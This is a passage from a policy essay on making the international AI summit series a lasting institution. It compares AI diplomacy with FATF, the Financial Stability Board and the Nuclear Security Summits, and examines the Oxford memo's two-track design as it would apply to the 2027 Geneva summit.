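Britain's withdrawal would be harder to absorb, because Britain pays for one project and coordinates the other. It has never tried to leave, so the evidence from 2025 can't show what would happen if it did. Its funding looks safe for now. The government allocated AISI £240 million in 2025, according to the Greek site reporter.gr, which puts the annual budget at about £66 million, so the money would last more than three and a half years. If Britain lost interest, other countries could keep the published text and the testing software, but would have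 to replace the staff and negotiate their own access to models.

### What national money bought

The case for leaving one government in charge is that Britain got results quickly. Bengio's interim report appeared six months after the Bletchley summit, while the UN panel took far longer to produce its first report.

Britain also built an institute, AISI, that other countries want to work with. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release and attracting leading specialists despite paying less than companies do. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to expand its work beyond testing unreleased models, partly because it can no longer assume it will get access to them.

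AISI's most recent tests show why speed matters. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for AI models to attack, which it considered its hardest test of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help, and AISI reported that models had solved the test the first time it was used, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The network had no human defenders, so real companies might defend themselves better. If ten governments had needed to approve the design, they probably would not have agreed on it before the model was ready.

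That is a good argument for letting national institutes build and run the tests. It is less convincing for the Safety Report, which summarises research and does not depend on secret access to models. Several governments could share the cost of 14 staff without slowing the writers down, as long as none of them asked to approve the text.

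## How a host's initiative can become a shared institution

Funding is the easiest part of a project for a host government to share. If the government wants the project to continue after its own interest fades, it also has to let others choose the participants, the subject and the next leader. Governments have tried this in other fields, and three of those attempts grew out of summits, as AI diplomacy has.

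### A task force on money laundering

France hosted the G7 summit in Paris in July 1989, at a time when drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks. The leaders agreed to set up a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and asked France to call its first meeting. Eight other countries, including Switzerland, joined the G7 members, along with the European Commission. The following year the group issued 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers.

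The leaders had asked only for a report, so the task force could have disbanded then. Its members kept it going, and France gave up the chair. Members now choose the president and agree on the standards by consensus. A permanent staff works at the OECD's headquarters in Paris but answers to the task force. For 30 years the task force's mandate had an end date, so ministers had to keep deciding whether to renew it. They made it open-ended in 2019.

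The task force's roughly 40 members set its standards, but some 200 countries and territories have promised to apply them, including about 160 that are not members. Most made that commitment through regional bodies. A country that falls short can end up on a public list. In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks do much of the enforcing, because they treat business with a listed country as risky. The task force can therefore put pressure on a government even though it cannot fine anyone.

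### A board that outlasted the 2008 crisis

The G20's small working groups of 2008, which Burnham cites as his model, finished their work within months. The more durable result was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which G20 leaders founded in London in April 2009, when Britain held the chair.

The G20 built the Financial Stability Board from a smaller forum that the G7 had set up in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, with a few staff at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The G20 kept the office and added China, India, Brazil and other large economies as members. The board's members appoint its chair, so its work can continue when the G20 presidency moves to another country. Mark Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018, which may explain why he now wants a "technological stability" body for AI.

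The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through six regional groups, according to Mondo Visione's *Andrew Bailey, Governor Bank Of England, Sets His Priorities As FSB Chair*. Bailey, its present chair, claims in *Strengthening global financial resilience* (2025) that the board's reforms have proven their worth.

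A review for the G20 was less favourable. Mondo Visione's *Incomplete Reform Implementation Leaves Financial System Vulnerable To Shocks, Warns FSB Chair* (2025) reports the review's interim finding that governments had not carried out the agreed reforms fully, on time or consistently, even though the board monitors them. This should worry Burnham, who has not yet said who would check that governments apply his principles.

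A standing body can take up a new danger without waiting for someone to host a summit. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers, Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned that frontier models could increase cyber risk and asked authorities to support the models' safe release (FSB, 2026). The board can do this because its mandate covers attacks on banks, but that mandate doesn't extend to attacks on hospitals.

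### Summits that ended on purpose

President Barack Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in 2010 for the first Nuclear Security Summit, to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2012 and the Netherlands hosted the third in 2014. Obama hosted the last in 2016, but Russia stayed away.

Governments brought their own promises to these meetings, such as to give up their highly enriched uranium. Smaller groups of governments also made joint promises, called "gift baskets", which others could join later. At the final summit, the participants adopted action plans for five existing bodies and partnerships, including the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol. Some also formed a contact group of officials, which has no permanent staff.

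The practical results lasted best, since uranium already removed from a country stayed out after the summits ended. A stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material also entered into force a month after the last summit, helped by years of pressure on governments to ratify it. Leaders' attention faded, and Obama's successor, who had no obligation to call another summit, did not call one. The atomic agency could take over much of the technical work, but its members include many states that Obama never invited, and the summit participants could not give those states instructions.

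### What the precedents had that AI lacks

| | FATF | FSB | Nuclear Security Summits | AI summit series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing home for the work | OECD offices | The G7's earlier forum in Basel | The atomic agency and others | None with the summits' membership |
| Who can apply the rules at home | Any country with banks | Any country with financial regulators | Countries with nuclear material | Mainly the few countries with frontier developers |
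| Cost of ignoring a promise | A public listing and wary banks | Critical reviews | Embarrassment at the next summit | Embarrassment, if anyone checks |
| American position at the start | In favour | In favour | Host | Signed in 2023, but now opposes new oversight bodies |

The two financial bodies had continuing work, and each acquired members, staff and a chair who did not depend on the original host. Obama wanted his summits to end, so he needed other bodies to take over the unfinished work. The AI summit series has neither arrangement, because its hosts have not agreed to end it or given it the means to continue without them.

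AI differs from all three cases in who has the power to act. Peru's government can order Peruvian banks to check their customers, but it can't order a Californian company to test a model, so a frontier AI standard gives it little to do at home. A condition of sale, of the kind Mottley and Macron have proposed, would give governments like Peru's something to enforce.

AI also changes much faster than money laundering. FATF has substantially rewritten its recommendations only a few times since 1990. If the UN panel is right, AI agents' software skills double at least once between annual summits. A new body would need a way to revise its tests without waiting for ministers.

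### The choices in the Oxford memo

The most detailed plan for turning the AI summits into something permanent is the January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio; Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and now directs AISI; Julia Morse, who wrote a book on blacklisting; two Google DeepMind employees; and researchers from Beijing and Shanghai. They did not all endorse every recommendation.

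| Decision | Options | The memo's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; turns by region; joint hosting | Bids from within the region whose turn it is |
| Who staffs it | The host with a small working group; a hybrid; a formal independent secretariat | The hybrid |
| Who attends | Whoever the host picks; a fixed membership; a core group plus guests; every country | Two tracks, one fixed and one open to guests |
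| Who sets the agenda | The host; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three hosts together, with a committee |

Under a fixed rotation, everyone knows years ahead who will host, but the turn may fall to a government that is not ready or not interested. Bidding finds a willing host but favours rich countries. Rotating among regions spreads the privilege more widely. Joint hosting splits the cost, but a summit can stall if the partners disagree.

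A host that runs everything with its own staff can adapt quickly, but records and contacts get lost when the next host takes over. A formal secretariat could keep them and track promises, though governments would first have to negotiate its powers and pay for it. Its location would also matter. The memo points out that China is not a member of the OECD, so Beijing might not trust a secretariat based there.

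Usually the organisation comes first and its staff then arrange the meetings, as with the UN's annual climate conferences. The AI summits would have to start with the meetings and build an organisation from them. Velasco and colleagues think this order keeps early costs down but could make later negotiations harder. FATF is an encouraging example of the same route, since it had members and standards decades before it had a permanent mandate.

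### Two tracks and a troika

Under the memo's package, a core group called "Track 1" would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be governments that meet agreed criteria, such as strong AI capabilities, leading developers in their jurisdiction, many experts, or developed regulation. The memo suggests including the EU and 15 states: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

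"Track 2" would discuss how AI can serve the public, and the host could invite a much wider range of countries to it. Track 2 members could produce their own results, but efforts to negotiate a political declaration would focus on Track 1.

Track 1 countries would vote on hosting bids two years before each summit. The past, current and next hosts would form a troika, and three successive hosts would plan a shared agenda, much as three successive holders of the EU Council presidency do. A small team would stay on from summit to summit while each host added its own staff. Officials and ministers from the core group would also meet between summits to review technical progress and check earlier promises.

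The memo gives the frontier agenda to a committee of Track 1 members but lets each host keep final authority over what its summit delivers, leaving unclear how the two would fit together. It also doesn't say how Track 1 would make decisions other than the choice of host. The United States or China could block a declaration if every member had to agree, and either could lose the vote and leave if a majority were enough.

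### What remained undone in July 2026

Eighteen months later, a smaller group led by the same author, Velasco, reviewed the results and found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. Most of the original recommendations had not been carried out, and the group again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings between summits.

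The memo had called for governments to name the next three hosts within six months. They had made some progress by the end of the New Delhi summit, announcing hosts for 2027 and 2028, but countries hadn't voted on the choices. An Indian official compared the process to "putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it", according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday*. The country that moves first then negotiates with any rivals, and the current host plays little part.

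Switzerland and the Emirates both wanted to host in 2027. The same article reported an agreement that Israel would host in 2028, but the Swiss president named the Emirates for that year in his New Delhi announcement. Plans may have changed, or the article's sources may have been wrong. Hickok and colleagues complain that without an open procedure or a multi-year agenda, civil society groups can only react to each announcement, which makes it hard for them to plan or raise money.

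Joint hosting did not become regular practice either. India had co-chaired the Paris summit with France, but a Swiss official told the Hindustan Times that this was a last-minute decision, and India did not offer Switzerland the same role in New Delhi.

The lack of progress is probably due to incentives. Organisers of the early summits attended the workshop behind the memo, so they did not lack advice. But a government that has just secured a summit has little reason to give up control of the agenda, and once the summit is over it no longer has that control. The best time for a host to accept limits is before its turn starts, ideally together with the next host. Switzerland and the Emirates could do this now.

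### A narrow subject, tied to the testing institutes

In *The AI Summit Series*, a GovAI post written before the Paris summit, Velasco argues that the series needs to find a niche before it adds more structure. She wants a forum that gives companies and civil society a real part, focuses mainly on advanced AI, and bases its agenda on the work of the government testing institutes.

She argues that ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN events to attend, and will skip a summit that offers nothing different. Those who come can't give five subjects serious attention in two days. Each new subject also adds commitments that someone has to track, which is hardest for a host with a small civil service.

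The institutes would supply expertise between summits, and the summit would give them political backing. In Velasco's plan, the summit might help them agree on a research programme, share data, develop common tests and perhaps prepare a joint response to an emerging danger. A framework lasting three to five years would keep hosts on the subject, and working groups would continue from one summit to the next.

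The argument about attention has held up fairly well. India's summit gained signatures by widening the subject, but technical experts and advocates criticised its content and design, as Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) noted. The case for tying summits to the institutes is weaker. China is outside their network, and the Oxford memo itself warns that relying heavily on the network could make Beijing feel excluded. The American institute has also stopped publishing its assessments of models. A summit that followed the network's work too closely would have both problems.

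*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a January 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, is more flexible, counting membership of the network in a potential host's favour but not requiring it. It also asks for enough neutrality to attract both the United States and China. Switzerland was one of the possible hosts identified through its poll and consultations. Neither Switzerland nor the Emirates belongs to the network, so the next two summits will depend on institutes that answer to other governments.

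### Small clubs and universal bodies

On the difficulties of large institutions, Velasco and colleagues cite *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, a 2006 article by the political scientist David Victor. Victor argued that talks among a few important countries could achieve more than talks that include everybody. A few countries produce most emissions, and they can tailor a deal to what each can deliver. In a universal negotiation, the text tends to shrink to what the most reluctant government will accept.

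The number of relationships gives a rough idea of the difference. A core group of 16 contains 120 pairs of participants who may need to settle something with each other, and a meeting of all UN members contains 18,528:

16 × 15 ÷ 2 = 120

193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528

UN members usually negotiate in blocs, which brings the number down, but each bloc then needs an agreement among its own members first.

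Universal bodies still have an advantage when many countries must carry out a rule, as with incident reporting. Small groups can add members later, as FATF did, but newcomers usually have to accept the existing standards. China did not join FATF until 2007, 18 years after it began.

Victor's reasoning also suggests a smaller AI club than the memo proposes. The United States and China hold so much of the computing power that the other 14 participants in Track 1 add very little. Italy and Spain are included for something other than their supercomputers, perhaps regulation, expertise or legitimacy. But if legitimacy counts, it is hard to explain why nobody on the list comes from Africa or Latin America. The memo mentions geographical diversity as a factor to consider but omits it from the final criteria.

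### When rules drive leaders away

Velasco and colleagues warn that if rules fixed a summit's agenda and guest list, the host might care less and guests might stay away. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it around their own interests, and their prominence helps negotiators get promises from other governments and companies. They consider sustained political will more important than any particular design.

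Sunak's summit supports them. He would probably have spent less of his own time on Bletchley if a committee had chosen the subject.

The financial precedents suggest that leaders matter more at some stages than others. FATF needed G7 leaders for one agreement in 1989, and finance ministries have done most of the work since. The nuclear summits, by contrast, needed leaders throughout and stopped when Obama left. Like FATF, an AI body might need leaders to create a duty, such as reporting incidents, and after that only when someone refuses to carry it out.

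Geneva is a good place to test this because Switzerland has already dropped the leaders' meeting, so it risks little by adopting rules that might have discouraged leaders from attending.

### The memo's package applied to Geneva

Suppose that the governments concerned adopted the Oxford package for June 2027. India, Switzerland and the Emirates would form the troika.

| Who decides? | Under the package | Who would lose influence |
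|---|---|---|
| Invitations | Track 1 members under agreed criteria; Switzerland and the steering committee for Track 2 | Switzerland, and states outside Track 1 that could now ask it for a full seat |
| Agenda | A Track 1 committee for frontier AI, with the troika keeping continuity; Switzerland for Track 2 | The Swiss government, and the Swiss MPs now pressing it |
| Text | Track 1 negotiates the declaration; Switzerland has the final word on what the summit delivers | States that would have joined the main negotiations |
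| Money and staff | Switzerland pays for the meeting; a small permanent team serves every host, with funding still to settle | Switzerland, slightly |
| Follow-up | The permanent team keeps the record and Track 1 reviews it between summits | Governments that would rather nobody checked |
| Next host | Track 1 votes on bids two years ahead | Every state outside Track 1 |

Under the two-year rule, Track 1 could first choose a host by vote for the 2029 summit. Switzerland announced its role 16 months before the Geneva summit rather than 24, and the Emirates are already due to host in 2028.

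Switzerland isn't on the memo's suggested list for Track 1, and only members of that group may bid to host, so a strict reading would bar Switzerland from hosting its own summit. Yet the memo also calls for neutral venues that both great powers will visit, and few countries fit that description better. The members could solve this by admitting Switzerland, perhaps for its concentration of AI researchers, or by letting any host join Track 1 for the three years it spends in the troika.

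The plan for regional turns has a similar flaw. No African or Latin American state is in Track 1, so no country could bid when either region's turn came. The United Arab Emirates is the only Middle Eastern member, so it would win unopposed whenever that region's turn came.

Thirteen of the 28 states at Bletchley are missing from the suggested group:

28 − 15 = 13

The excluded countries would include Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, though the EU would still represent Ireland. Kenya's exclusion would be especially awkward because it helped found the network of testing institutes and took part in joint tests. Norway and Barbados, which led talks of their own in the autumn, would also be excluded.

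Some of these countries would lose less than it appears. Kenya has no right to attend a summit now, and its influence in Geneva depends on its relationship with Switzerland. With published criteria, its officials would know how to qualify. But they now need to persuade only one host, while under the package they would have to satisfy 16 members, each of which would lose a little influence whenever another country joined.

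Members that have never hosted, such as Singapore, Canada and the United States, would benefit most clearly, because they would gain a say over the frontier agenda every year and a vote on the next host. It is doubtful that the US government wants either, given its opposition to new oversight bodies. The package could still work without American enthusiasm as long as US officials attended the technical meetings, but it would mean much less if none did.

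The core group would be easier to defend if Track 1 admitted the African Union as a member, as the G20 did in 2023. That would add one seat for more than 50 states. The Caribbean Community could have another. A group of eighteen would still be small enough to negotiate, and the regional rotation would no longer skip Africa.

### Objections from outside the room

Velasco and colleagues anticipate the objection that "a small club of rich countries" is deciding for everyone else. The UN's first Global Dialogue, by contrast, aimed to reflect the priorities of all nations, not only the most technologically advanced, IISD reported. The UN process can also claim a mandate from member states, which a club that chooses its own members can't. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told member states that they had created "a body with a mandate" rather than a summit, according to a United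 Nations transcript.

Switzerland has its own reasons to hesitate. Albert Rösti spoke at the Dialogue in July on behalf of about 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year. La Télé reports that the coalition wants processes in which groups outside government have a genuine role. It would be uncomfortable for him to host a summit that left most of those governments and nearly all campaigners out of the main negotiations.

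Campaigners also object that the memo gives companies a place in the core group and puts most other voices in the wider one. Velasco's own GovAI post suggested equal representation for different groups on planning committees. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the Geneva agenda, and they want substantive talks to be held in public. Governments might reasonably close a session on an unreleased model's weaknesses, but that isn't a reason for only companies to help plan the other sessions.

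The paper responds that a smaller group can achieve results, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions. It calls for regular contact between the summits and the UN, and would let Track 1's criteria change over time. This response is stronger now that the General Assembly has set up a dialogue where every member may speak. An excluded government can also join China's WAICO, but supporters of a common approach are unlikely to want that.

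Their answer works best for technical questions. Barbados loses little if 16 governments settle how to log a model's outputs, provided they publish the method. Their answer works badly when the club decides who gets protection. Suppose Track 1 persuades developers to warn its members' banks 30 days before releasing a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A bank in Nairobi that uses the same software gets no warning, so its staff start looking for the flaws on the day criminals get the model. A place in the public-interest track would not help them, but a rule that every UN member receives such warnings at the same time would. Developers would then have to trust more recipients with the secret.
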